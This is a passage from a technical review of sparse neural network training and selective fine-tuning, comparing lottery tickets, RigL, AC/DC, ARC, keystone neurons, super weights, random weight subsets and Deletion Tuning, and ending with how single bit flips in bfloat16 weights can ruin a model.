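The amount of computation the method needs has not fallen much since. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment on three image models, including a small vision transformer. They trained each at 20 levels of sparsity, down to about 1.2% of the weights, and wrote that the slow iterative search is still necessary. Subnetworks with about 10% of the weights matched the dense networks in almost all cases, but accuracy fell at higher sparsity.

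*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) accepts that winning tickets exist but concludes that they have not become a practical way to train. It quotes Frankle as saying in 2023 that he no longer thought people should research lottery tickets, although the original lottery ticket paper still held lessons for how to do research. To reduce the compute used in training, a method has to find a good mask without first training the dense network many times.

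### Choosing the mask before training

The most direct way to train a sparse network from the start is to choose which connections to keep while the weights are still random, then keep that selection fixed. SNIP scores each connection by how sensitive the network's error is to it, while GraSP tries to preserve the flow of gradients. Scoring takes little computation, so training a network with 10% of its weights would need roughly 10% of the dense network's operations if chips could skip the zeros.

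*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) compares SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow with random pruning, pruning after training, and lottery tickets with rewinding. In *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026), Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues cite it for the conclusion that masks chosen before training often perform worse than those from methods that start with a dense network.

*Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (Singh and Liu, 2021) discusses the finding that, when a network is pruned at initialization, randomly shuffling which connections are kept within each layer, or giving the kept connections new random weights, can leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. Suppose a method keeps 100 of a layer's 1,000 weights. If any other 100 work as well, the method has found a suitable number of weights for that layer but has not identified which ones matter. Singh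 and Liu found that the kept weights had almost the same distribution of values before and after these changes, so the altered networks were statistically very similar to the originals.

Frankle and colleagues' results suggest a reason for the failure. Even after training the full ResNet-50 to obtain a mask, they could not find a very sparse subnetwork that matched the full network when trained from the initial random weights. A method that uses only those random weights has less information. Such a subnetwork may still exist, and the existence proofs guarantee suitable ones in large enough random networks, but they don't provide a way to find them with little computation. Tsayag and Lindenbaum found some by training a gate for every weight, which is itself a form of full-sized training.

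### Changing the mask during training

Another approach is to start with a random mask and improve it during training. RigL regularly removes the smallest active weights and activates the same number of missing ones, so the network stays equally sparse. It activates the missing weights with the largest gradients, because moving those away from zero would change the error fastest. A missing weight still has a gradient because the gradient is the weight's input multiplied by the gradient at its output. If these are 2 and 0.3, the weight's gradient is 0.6 whether or not the weight is zero.

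RigL uses the gradients of the missing weights only when it changes the mask. In Nittala and colleagues' language-model experiment, the mask changed every 100 steps, so calculating these gradients added little computation. But a newly activated weight has to grow before the next mask change, or RigL may delete it again.

Top-KAST computes the network's output with a small set of weights but updates a larger set, which gives weights not used in the output more opportunity to develop. In the ResNet-50 experiment below, it used 5% of the weights for the output and updated 50%.

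### Alternating dense and sparse phases

AC/DC alternates between training the full (dense) network and a sparse one. It first trains all the weights for a short time, then deletes the smallest and trains the rest. After several passes over the data, it restores the deleted weights and repeats the cycle, ending with a sparse phase. A weight deleted early can therefore return and prove useful, but the dense phases take a lot of computation.

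Nittala and colleagues found that many restored weights were near zero but had large gradients, which made them the most likely to change the mask. They designed ARC, a version that uses less compute because it restores only the missing weights with the largest gradients. On ResNet-50, the final network keeps 5% of the weights in the layers that ARC prunes, and the phases that replace AC/DC's dense phases use about 31% of those weights. Only the first five of the 100 passes over the data are fully dense.

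| Method, ResNet-50 at 95% sparsity | ImageNet accuracy | Training operations compared with dense | Operations per image after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC/DC | 73.1% | 53% | 11% |
| ARC, with restored weights starting at zero | 73.1% | 24% | 11% |
| Top-KAST | 72.0% | 22% | 8% |
| RigL | 69.7% | 13% | 12% |

ARC matched AC/DC's accuracy with less than half the operations. The table does not include a dense network's accuracy, but Frankle and colleagues' dense ResNet-50 reached 76.1% with a somewhat different training schedule. Compared with that network, ARC used about a quarter of the operations and was about three points less accurate. RigL used about half as many operations as ARC, so its lower score does not show that it would be less accurate with the same number of operations.

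In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, ARC at 70% sparsity reached 76.5% accuracy with about 48% of the dense network's operations. AC/DC reached 75.9% with 68% of the operations, and RigL reached 73.9% with 37%. These shares assume that the dense network uses 27.8 billion operations per image, which follows from AC/DC's reported operation counts at two sparsities. The paper reports no dense accuracy for this model either.

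The dense phases can also be much shorter. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Nittala and colleagues trained in cycles of 20 epochs (passes over the training data) and reduced the dense part of each cycle from ten epochs to three with little loss of accuracy. When they replaced the dense phases with training on a subset of weights, accuracy was lower if the subset was random than if it was chosen by gradient. So a sparse network benefits from temporarily regaining particular missing weights, but it does not need all of them back.

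### Weight signs and optimizers

A temporary connection may provide a weight with the right sign. Suppose the only path from an input x to the output multiplies it by two weights, a and b, which both start at 0.5, and the correct output is −x. Their product has to become −1, so one weight must turn negative. But each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both shrink together and slow down as they approach zero. If they are exactly equal, neither crosses zero.

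A dense network might also contain a path with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. Their product is already negative, so training only has to increase their magnitudes, and pruning can later remove the path that started with the wrong sign. Real networks have unequal weights and noisy gradients, which help weights cross zero, but a sparse network still has fewer alternative paths.

Research on the role of signs goes back to *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), in which Zhou, Lan and colleagues varied the parts of the original procedure separately. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) claims in its subtitle that sign is "all we need" to win the lottery. If that is right, a search would need to find only a mask and the sign of each weight, though it would still need a way to learn both.

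Nittala and colleagues recorded when each weight in the final sparse network last changed sign. Most signs had settled by the end of the first dense phase, and later changes happened mainly in the dense phases that followed. They also tried setting restored weights to zero instead of their old values, so that the current gradient would determine their signs. With ARC, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.1% to 73.1% but lowered DeiT-Small's from 76.5% to 76.2%. Wrong signs may therefore be one obstacle to sparse training, but correcting them this way does not help every network.

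The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may be another obstacle. Transformers usually train with Adam or AdamW, which adjust each step so that weights move by similar amounts whether their gradients are large or small. This keeps training stable, but Jacobs, Jain and Burkholz (2026) argue in *HORST* that it also pushes weights towards similar sizes. Pruning works best when a few weights are large and the rest are near zero.

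HORST combines Adam's step with a rule that moves large weights more than small ones. In that rule, the change to a weight θ is proportional to

√(θ² + γ²)

where γ is a small constant. If γ is 0.01, a weight of 1 moves about 70 times as far as a weight of 0.01 with the same gradient. Large weights can keep growing while small ones stay small and easy to delete.

The same rule makes it harder for a weight to change sign, because its steps shrink near zero. This is one reason Jacobs and colleagues combine HORST with AC/DC. They report better results than with AdamW at every sparsity they tested, in both vision and language tasks, with the largest gains in the sparsest networks. However, training still includes AC/DC's dense phases and the computation they require.

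### Why fewer operations need not save time

The operation counts for these methods assume that a chip can skip every zero. Nittala and colleagues stored their networks as ordinary full matrices with masks and did not demonstrate any saving in running time.

Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a block with scattered zeros takes as long as a full one. To skip the zeros, the chip has to keep a record of where the remaining weights are, fetch the matching inputs from different places in memory, and work without its fastest circuits. According to Leo Gao and colleagues' figures for the H100 chip, about 94% of a network's weights would have to be removed for it to run as fast as the full network. With 95% removed, it would run at most about 1.2 times as fast.

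Storing the positions of the remaining weights also takes memory. If each weight and each position takes 16 bits, a matrix with half its weights removed takes as much space as a full one.

The 2:4 pattern keeps two of every four neighbouring weights. Recording the position of each kept weight within its group takes only two bits, so a group of four 16-bit weights takes 36 bits instead of 64. The chip can also process the groups in a regular order. But the pattern removes only half the multiplications, so it can at most double the speed.

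The gain in training is smaller still. Each weight matrix requires three multiplications of similar size:

- weights × inputs, to compute the output;
- transposed weights × output gradients, to send gradients back to the previous layer;
- output gradients × inputs, to find how the weights should change.

The third multiplication does not use the weights, so zeros in the weight matrix do not directly shorten it. The second uses the transposed weight matrix, where a group of four may contain anywhere from zero to four nonzero weights. If only the first multiplication runs twice as fast, the total time for all three falls by a sixth. If the pattern also holds in the transposed matrix, the second can run twice as fast too, and the total falls by a third. The overall gain is smaller because training also includes other work, such as normalisation and moving data between chips.

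ResNet-50 loses little accuracy with the 2:4 pattern. ARC reached 76.1% with it and AC/DC reached 76.4%, similar to the dense network in Frankle and colleagues' experiment. Nittala and colleagues did not measure speed here, and the pattern gave no speed-up in Xu and colleagues' tests on TPU chips.

### Compared with a smaller dense network

The fairest comparison for sparse training is with a smaller dense network, which also saves compute. Nittala and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, allows a rough version of this comparison. They trained for 600,000 steps and removed 80% of the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices, leaving the token table intact. They did not train a matching dense model, but they cite a public reproduction that used the same text collection and had a perplexity of about 17.3.

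Each method's schedule determines the average share of those matrix weights it uses during training. AC/DC uses all of them for half the steps and 20% for the other half, an average of 60%. ARC uses all of them for 120,000 steps, about 40% for 180,000 steps and 20% for 300,000 steps, an average of 42%. RigL uses 20% throughout.

A scaling law can then estimate how small a dense model could be and still perform as well. Such a law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs in order to predict loss, the logarithm of perplexity. For dense language models with plenty of training text, Kaplan and others (2020) found that loss is roughly proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of weights outside the token table. ARC's loss was 3.056, compared with about 2.85 for the dense reproduction, so the equivalent dense model would have

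(2.85 / 3.056)^(1/0.076) ≈ 0.40

or 40% of the original matrix weights.

| Method | Perplexity | Average share of weights used in training | Estimated size of an equally good dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | About 17.3 | 100% | 100% |
| ARC | 21.25 | 42% | 40% |
| AC/DC | 23.03 | 60% | 28% |
| RigL | 23.07 | 20% | 28% |

By this estimate, training a smaller dense model would have taken about as much computation as training ARC and less than half as much as AC/DC. RigL takes about 30% fewer operations than an equally good dense model, provided that the chip can skip every zero. These figures are imprecise. If the dense loss were 2.87 instead of 2.85, the dense model equivalent to ARC would have 44% of the weights, and ARC would take slightly less computation than that model instead of slightly more. Each sparse result also comes from one training run.

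A sparse scaling law would replace this estimate with a formula that researchers fit directly to sparse models of many sizes. Its central quantity can be written as k, the number of dense weights that each remaining weight is worth. If a network lost 80% of its weights at no cost in quality, k would be 5. If it performed no better than a dense network with the same number of weights, k would be 1. Sparse training then saves operations when

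k × final share of weights > average share of weights during training

In the GPT-2 estimates, k is about 2 for ARC and 1.4 for the other two methods. Pruning after training can give lower values. LLaMA-2-70B had about seven billion weights left at 90% sparsity but did worse than the intact 7B model, so its k was below 1.

The same estimates favour sparsity more after training. ARC's finished model has 20% of the original matrix weights and performs like a dense model with 40% of them, so each token would need about half as much matrix arithmetic. A method that saves nothing in training can therefore still be worth using for a model that will serve many users. Whether it is worth using on current chips again depends on how quickly they can handle scattered zeros.

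### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models reduce the computation per token without scattering zeros through the weight matrices. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small learned router sends each token through only a few of the parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for any one token, so it needs roughly a tenth of the matrix arithmetic of a dense model of the same size, both in training and in use.

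This works on current chips because each expert consists of full matrices. The chip can gather all the tokens assigned to the same expert and multiply them as one block. But the developer still has to store all 30 billion weights, and in a large model the experts are usually on different chips, so the chips have to send tokens to one another. If too many tokens go to the same expert, other chips may have to wait.

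A dense model with 3 billion weights would need about the same arithmetic per token and much less memory, but the larger model has ten times as many weights to store what it learns. Adler and Shavit showed that the number of weights must grow with the number of features a network computes, which is one reason to expect the extra capacity to help.

As with activation sparsity in general, different tokens use different parts of the network, so a small fixed set of weights is not necessarily enough, even though only a small number are active for each token. Some experts may matter mainly for certain languages or subjects, but developers usually train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly, so that every expert gets training and no chip is overloaded.

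To test for a small sufficient set, a researcher would have to keep the same few experts for every token, delete the rest, and measure what the model can still do. The removal experiments test which units are necessary, not which are sufficient, but they also don't suggest that routing makes the critical set smaller. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had the largest set of keystone neurons of all the models Ji and colleagues tested, though a model with so many parallel experts also has more units that could qualify.

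## Fine-tuning only a few units or weights

A winning ticket has to work without the rest of the network. Fine-tuning a few weights is an easier test, because the others stay frozen at their pretrained values and the trained weights only have to adjust what the network already does. Two papers from 2026 tried fine-tuning only the parts of a model that seem to matter most, and they reached opposite conclusions.

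Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on 2,251 science questions from ARC-Easy. They updated only 100 to 8,192 of what they call super weights, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned only the keystone neurons of two Llama models on 10,000 worked maths problems. These models did better than versions with every weight fine-tuned.

The standard comparison for such experiments is LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

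new W = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here r is the rank and α is a fixed scale. An attention matrix in OLMo-1B has 2,048 × 2,048 entries, or 4.2 million. With r = 8, B is 2,048 × 8 and A is 8 × 2,048, so LoRA trains only 32,768 numbers per matrix. LoRA adjusts every entry of W, but it can't adjust them independently, because changing one number in B changes a whole row of W. OLMo-1B has 64 attention matrices, which makes 2.1 million trainable numbers, or 0.16% of the model's size.

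### Training the largest weights

| What training could change in OLMo-1B | Numbers trained | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| Top-ranked weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Top-ranked weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| The same 4,096 weights and their neighbours | About 36,900 | 25.59% |
| Random weights in the down projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88% |
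| LoRA on the down projections | 1.3 million | 68.77% |

Training 8,192 top-ranked weights also gave about 25%, and OLMo-7B fell from 73.3% to about 26%. Subramanian and colleagues added the eight neighbours of each weight in its matrix to give it some local context. But the order of channels in a network is arbitrary, so a weight has no special connection to the one diagonally next to it, and this test provides little evidence about context.

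The random control was run only once. Its 38-point gap to the top-ranked weights still shows that training 4,096 scattered weights need not ruin the model, since repeated LoRA runs differed by only about half a point. But we can't rank random weights against LoRA, because LoRA's 66.88% also comes from a single run. Over ten random seeds, LoRA averaged 62.90% with a standard deviation of 0.45, so the single run is almost nine standard deviations above the mean. Some other setting probably differed, since chance can hardly explain a difference that large. In OLMo-7B, the single LoRA run reached 77.3%, but the ten-seed mean was 66.05%, seven points below the model before fine-tuning.

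The paper concludes that successful fine-tuning needs coordinated changes across whole layers. Its results don't support this well, since the uncoordinated random weights scored higher than LoRA's average over ten seeds.

It is also unclear which weights the researchers trained. The methods section describes ranking all weights by size, while the limitations section describes training the positions that Yu and colleagues found by tracing activation spikes. Those positions cannot make up the whole of any set, because Yu and colleagues list only two weights for OLMo-1B, and Subramanian and colleagues found only 58 spike-producing positions in 1,000 passages. Most of the weights in a set of 100 or 8,192 must therefore have been chosen another way, presumably by size, which is a poor guide to importance. If the researchers did rank by size, the random control also differed in location, because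 only 52 of the top 100 weights were in down projections.

The collapse may come partly from the learning rate. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, here 0.0001. Such a step changes the output by 0.0001 if the weight's input is 1, but by 0.1 if the input is 1,000. A rate that suits random weights could therefore be far too high for a super weight, and the paper reports only one rate for all these runs. According to its theoretical appendix, an optimizer that accounted for curvature would take smaller steps at such weights, but Adam only partly does so.

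The direct measurements of curvature are less clear. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the researchers compared the curvature of selected weights with that of random weights from the same matrix. The median ratio of selected to random was 0.86 and the largest was 74.5, so most of the selected weights were no more sensitive than random ones, but a few were much more so. A few unstable weights might ruin a training run. But direct training changed the weights by only 8% on average and 31% at most, and halving the critical units of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did little harm. If step size is the cause, the damage probably came from many large weights moving together.

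Subramanian and colleagues suggest instead that the trained weights memorised the questions, because the training loss fell while predictions on new text became much worse. But a hundred 32-bit weights hold only 3,200 bits, which is too few to memorise the answers to 2,251 four-option questions, since those take about 4,500 bits.

### Training keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues compared three versions of each model: the original, one with all weights trained, and one with only the keystone neurons trained. They fine-tuned separately for mathematics and for WildGuard, which tests whether a model can label a request as safe or unsafe. GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems.

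| Model and test | Original | All weights trained | Keystone neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 49.6% | 31.4% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 83.4% | 70.1% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU (after maths training) | 70.9% | 62.5% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, WildGuard | 71.5% | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH500 | 23.6% | 25.0% | 29.8% |
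| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GSM8K | 29.3% | 45.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MMLU (after maths training) | 41.1% | 41.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, WildGuard | 52.0% | 69.2% | 73.4% |

The larger model has 90 keystone neurons. Each uses 4,096 weights, so training could change about 369,000 weights, or 0.005% of the model.

Keystone training of the 8B model beat full training by 19.8 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, mostly because full training lowered the model's score by 18.2 points. Keystone training raised the score by only 1.6 points, or eight more correct answers out of 500, which is less than the standard error of about 2.2 points.

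The full training may have used a poor learning rate. Ji and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both versions and report no other rate. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried three rates for full fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 18.4% at 10⁻⁶, 21.2% at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 19.4% at 10⁻⁵, so the best of the three was about a seventh of Ji and colleagues' rate. The data and model differ, but results at a single rate are weak evidence that full training does harm.

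The other results are harder to dismiss because full training also improved the models. The 1B model gained 16 points on GSM8K from full training and 21 from keystone training. On WildGuard, the 8B model gained 4 points from full training and 11 from keystone training. Harm from full training therefore can't explain the keystone neurons' advantage in these two cases, though a better learning rate might have narrowed it.

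Part of the gain on GSM8K may come from learning how to present an answer. Lu and colleagues tested the same 1B model on GSM8K before any training and measured 1.2%, compared with 29.3% in the other paper. The starting score evidently depends heavily on the prompt and on how researchers extract the answer. Ji and colleagues count only an answer inside a marked box, and every training example ends with a boxed answer. A model that learned to use the box reliably would score higher without getting better at arithmetic.

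They attribute the success of keystone training to a very small recalibration of important channels. They report that the keystone weights in the 8B model changed by an average of 5 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ under full training. The first figure is implausibly small if it covers only the trained weights. Training took about 625 steps at learning rates of up to 2 × 10⁻⁵, so a single typical step would be hundreds of times larger than the reported total change. The average may also include frozen weights. If so, dividing it by the keystone neurons' share of all neurons, 0.0072%, gives an average change of 7 × 10⁻⁴ for the keystone weights, which is more than under full training.

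The experiment lacks an important control in which the researchers fine-tune random neurons. The appendix adds several controls for the removal tests, but none of this kind and none with LoRA. The results therefore show that training these 90 neurons can work, but not that these particular neurons are necessary.

### Random weights work if they move further

Reinforcement learning offers better evidence on whether the choice of weights matters. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, used a version in which a program can check each answer. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the program gives each a reward. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

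advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and on sorting names alphabetically. In each run they trained a fixed, random 1% of the weights and froze the rest. Nearly all of the 20 random choices matched or beat full training. Any two of these choices shared about as few weights as chance would predict, so the successful runs had no special subset in common. Training the same number of weights from only the first or last layer worked less well.

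These subsets depend on the other 99% of the network, which still does nearly all of the computation, so they are not winning tickets despite the name of the hypothesis.

Random subsets stopped working when they became small enough. Performance stayed close to that of full training down to about 0.05% of the weights, then fell sharply at 0.01%. The learning rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model suggest a reason:

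| Share of weights trained | Learning rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000001 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01% | 0.004 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Adewuyi and colleagues found that sparser subsets needed higher learning rates. If a hundredth of the weights each move a hundred times as far, their combined effect on the output can be about the same. The last column stays constant down to 0.1%, then falls. Below that, the few remaining weights would probably have to move so far that training became unstable, and the researchers saw more failed runs at extreme sparsity.

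This also weakens an argument that Subramanian and colleagues make against sparse training. They prove that k of a model's N weights capture, on average, only k/N of the directions that matter for fine-tuning, or about six in a million for 8,192 weights in OLMo-1B. But a small fraction can be enough if the trained weights take larger steps.

Adewuyi and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the opposite conclusion. If only r independent directions of change noticeably affect the model's answers, and each is spread over many weights, then a random subset of somewhat more than r weights can reproduce any useful change. They estimated r at about 44 for one of the smaller models, using the gradients of 150 training steps. By that estimate a few hundred weights should be enough, yet performance fell sharply with only about 49,000 trainable weights. The estimate could not have exceeded 150,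 because it came from 150 gradients. The argument may explain why the choice of subset hardly matters, but it doesn't predict how many weights training needs.

Lu and colleagues repeated the random-subset method on larger models, alongside LoRA and a method that only deletes weights. All of these runs used reinforcement learning.

| What training changed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, six maths tests |
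|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 60.3% | 40.2% |
| All weights | 60.5% | 83.2% | 51.9% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 59.3% | 83.4% | 52.1% |
| A random 1% of weights | 60.7% | 83.3% | 52.0% |
| A random 0.05% of weights | 58.6% | 83.1% | 51.2% |
| Deletions only | 54.4% | 83.6% | 52.3% |

Each figure is the best score among several saved versions of the model, which inflates every method's score somewhat. For the models with seven and eight billion parameters, the scores are too close to rank the methods. Training a random 0.05% of the weights, chosen without regard to their importance or to each other, still captured nearly all of the gain.

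Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies given answers, may work with even smaller subsets on easier tasks. Adewuyi and colleagues cite Xu and Zhang (2024), who found that training a random 0.001% of the weights matched full training on tests of language understanding. That is a smaller share than the keystone neurons make up in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so random neurons might have done as well as keystone neurons on those tests.

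### An experiment to decide between the two results

A difference in learning rate may reconcile the two papers' results. A weight with an unusually large effect on the network needs small steps, while an ordinary weight in a small subset needs large ones. Ji and colleagues trained neurons that are strongly active on every task at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which may have suited those neurons. Subramanian and colleagues used a rate five times higher, which suited random weights but may have been too high for some of the largest weights. The learning rate is only one possible explanation, because the papers also differ in model, task, number of trained weights, and whether they trained whole neurons or scattered weights.

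An experiment on one model and one set of training data could settle the matter. It would compare four groups with equal numbers of trainable weights: keystone neurons, random neurons from the same matrices, the largest weights together with the known super weights, and random weights from the same matrices as the third group. Researchers would train each group at a wide range of learning rates, with several seeds, and choose the best rate using questions not used in the final test.

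If the keystone neurons still outperform random neurons when each group is trained at its best learning rate, their importance makes them better to train. If the two groups do equally well, the benefit comes from training few weights, regardless of which ones. If the largest weights fail at every learning rate while the matched random weights succeed, Subramanian and colleagues are right that such weights cannot be trained alone. Testing the models on unrelated tasks would also show whether training any one group better preserves other abilities.

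### Where ordinary training makes its changes

Training leaves many weights almost unchanged even when all of them are allowed to change. Both Adewuyi and colleagues and Lu and colleagues cite a finding by Mukherjee and others (2025) that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning changes far more of them. The share depends on what counts as a change. Lu and colleagues, for example, ignore any change below 0.1% of a weight's value because it would be too small to represent in a common 16-bit format.

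The changes don't concentrate on the most prominent weights. Lu and colleagues approximated each weight matrix by its 128 strongest patterns and marked the larger half of the entries in that approximation. If the changes were scattered at random, half would fall on marked entries, but after full training with reinforcement learning, only 41% to 46% did. The difference is small, but it is some evidence against the idea that a model learns best by adjusting its most important weights.

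LoRA does not depend on changing a few particular weights. Subramanian and colleagues found the 1,000 positions where a trained LoRA had changed OLMo-1B's matrices most, then trained again with the corresponding parts of LoRA frozen. Accuracy was 62.77%, compared with 62.72% without freezing. By contrast, removing two of the model's own weights had reduced accuracy to 27%.

### Thirteen numbers

Fine-tuning can train far fewer values than any of these subsets contains if each value affects many weights. Subramanian and colleagues describe a method from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris and others, 2026) that used reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematical reasoning. It splits a weight matrix into its main patterns and freezes them. It then combines these with fixed random patterns and trains 13 numbers, each of which sets how strongly one random pattern contributes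 across the whole matrix.

The method changes far more than 13 weights, so this result doesn't show that 13 weights are enough. But training only 13 numbers does limit how much the model could have learned. At 32 bits each, they hold 416 bits, about as much as 52 letters of plain text. The frozen patterns contain nothing specific to the task, so training added only those 416 bits, which is too little to store a course in mathematics. The ability must already have been in the model, and training made the model use it more often.

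Repeated sampling supports this view. Lu and colleagues sampled 128 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each GSM8K problem. Before any fine-tuning, the model solved 95.3% of the problems at least once but only 53.2% on an average single attempt. After training by deletion, the figures were 99.6% and 81.8%. The model solved some problems it had never solved before, but most of the improvement was in reliability.

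### Learning by deletion

Lu and colleagues propose Deletion Tuning, which aims to improve a model by setting some of its weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. It learns a mask over the gate projections with much the same technique that Chang and Bergen used to find bigram subnetworks. Each weight has a trainable number G. After training, the network keeps every weight with a positive G and sets the others to zero.

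Deletion Tuning removed 0.046% of the weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 3.7 million, and the resulting model did as well as the fully trained version. The method also matched full training in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, scoring 58.5% against 58.4%, but it did less well in small models. Deleting a single weight can ruin Mistral-7B, but Deletion Tuning never touches the known super weights, because they are in down projections and it deletes only from gate projections.

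The small share of deleted weights comes partly from the starting values of G, which already delete about 0.18% of the gate-projection weights, or 0.043% of this model. The final share is only slightly higher, so training mostly determined which weights to delete. That choice mattered a great deal, because deleting the weights with the lowest Wanda scores, without any training, left all six models in the main comparison within about 2.4 points of where they started.

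This helps explain why random subsets work in one setting and not in another. Almost any positions work if training can choose the values there. If training can only set values to zero, the model has to learn through the choice of which ones to zero, as in the proofs about pruning random networks.

Deletion Tuning also preserved other abilities best. Lu and colleagues trained three Llama models on GSM8K, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.1 points with full training and by up to 5.4 points with LoRA or random subsets, but stayed within one point of the original with Deletion Tuning. Training only a few weights is therefore not enough to protect a model's other abilities. Something else, such as the low learning rate or the particular neurons, must explain the keystone results on MMLU.

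### What an 8B model saves

Selective fine-tuning reduces memory use much more than computation. Full fine-tuning, like pretraining, requires three multiplications for each weight matrix, each taking about two operations per weight per token. A model with eight billion weights therefore needs about 48 billion operations per token. Freezing nearly all the weights removes almost all of the multiplication that computes the weight gradients, leaving about 32 billion operations, a third fewer.

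The other two multiplications remain because the network still has to produce an answer and the error still has to travel back to the trained weights. If those weights were all in the last quarter of the layers, the gradients could stop there, and the total would fall to about 20 billion operations per token. But the positions behind OLMo-1B's most consistent activation spikes run from layer 1 to layer 12 of 16, and the keystone neurons in Llama models are spread fairly evenly over the layers. Training only a few weights saves a smaller share in reinforcement learning, because generating the answers takes at least another 16 billion operations per token. At that minimum, the total falls by a quarter, from 64 to 48 billion.

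Fine-tuning only a few weights can take as much computation as fine-tuning all of them. Ji et al. and Adewuyi et al. both computed the gradients of all weights and then set most of them to zero. Skipping the unneeded gradients is easy for whole neurons, whose weights fill complete rows or columns of a matrix, but harder for scattered weights.

Freezing weights saves memory because training stores several extra numbers for each weight it updates. In a common setup, each trained weight takes 2 bytes for the working copy, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a higher-precision copy and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen weight needs only the 2 bytes for the working copy.

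| What is trained in an 8B Llama model | Numbers trained | Working copy of the model | Gradients, precise copies and optimizer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 8 billion | 16 GB | 112 GB | 128 GB |
| A random 1% of weights | 80 million | 16 GB | About 1.4 GB, with positions | 17.4 GB |
| LoRA, rank 8, on attention | 6.8 million | 16 GB | About 0.1 GB | 16.1 GB |
| 90 keystone neurons | 369,000 | 16 GB | About 0.005 GB | 16.0 GB |

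These totals leave out the activations that training keeps for the backward pass, which can take many more gigabytes on long texts. They also assume that the software skips the frozen weights. Deletion Tuning's total would fall between those of full training and LoRA, because it trains one number for each of the model's 1.9 billion gate-projection weights, even though it deletes very few of them.

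Fine-tuning the keystone neurons instead of using LoRA would save only another 0.1 GB of memory out of 16, so memory savings are little reason to look for critical units. None of these methods reduces the cost of pretraining, which produced the frozen weights.

Very small changes are more useful for storage. The fully trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct takes about 30 GB on disk at 32-bit precision, while a rank-1 LoRA takes 10 MB and the compressed list of deletions takes 8.4 MB. Storing a thousand versions of the model for different tasks would take 30 TB as full copies, but about 10 GB as either kind of small change, plus one copy of the original.

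## Hardware faults and deliberate changes to weights

Fine-tuning, a failing memory chip or an intruder can change a network's weights. If the network depends on a few units, a change that reaches those units should do far more harm than the same change elsewhere. How much this matters depends on whether the change comes from a random fault, an intruder who can alter a few stored bits, or someone who holds all the weights. A user who controls only the input cannot change the weights, but might still try to push critical units to unusual values.

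### Two reasons why one bit can ruin a model

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and the usual fault is a bit flip, which turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, work out the effect for bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format common in language models. One bit gives the sign s, eight give an exponent e between 0 and 255, and seven give a fraction f between 0 and 1:

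weight = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f)

For a weight of 0.5, e is 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these eight bits makes e 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Of the other fifteen possible flips, six make the weight smaller, one doubles it, one reverses its sign, and seven increase it by at most half.

The first exponent bit is 0 for every weight with an absolute value below 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network. Flipping that bit, one of the sixteen in each weight, can therefore make almost any weight enormous, however little it mattered before. This failure comes from the number format, so it can happen even in a network without critical units.

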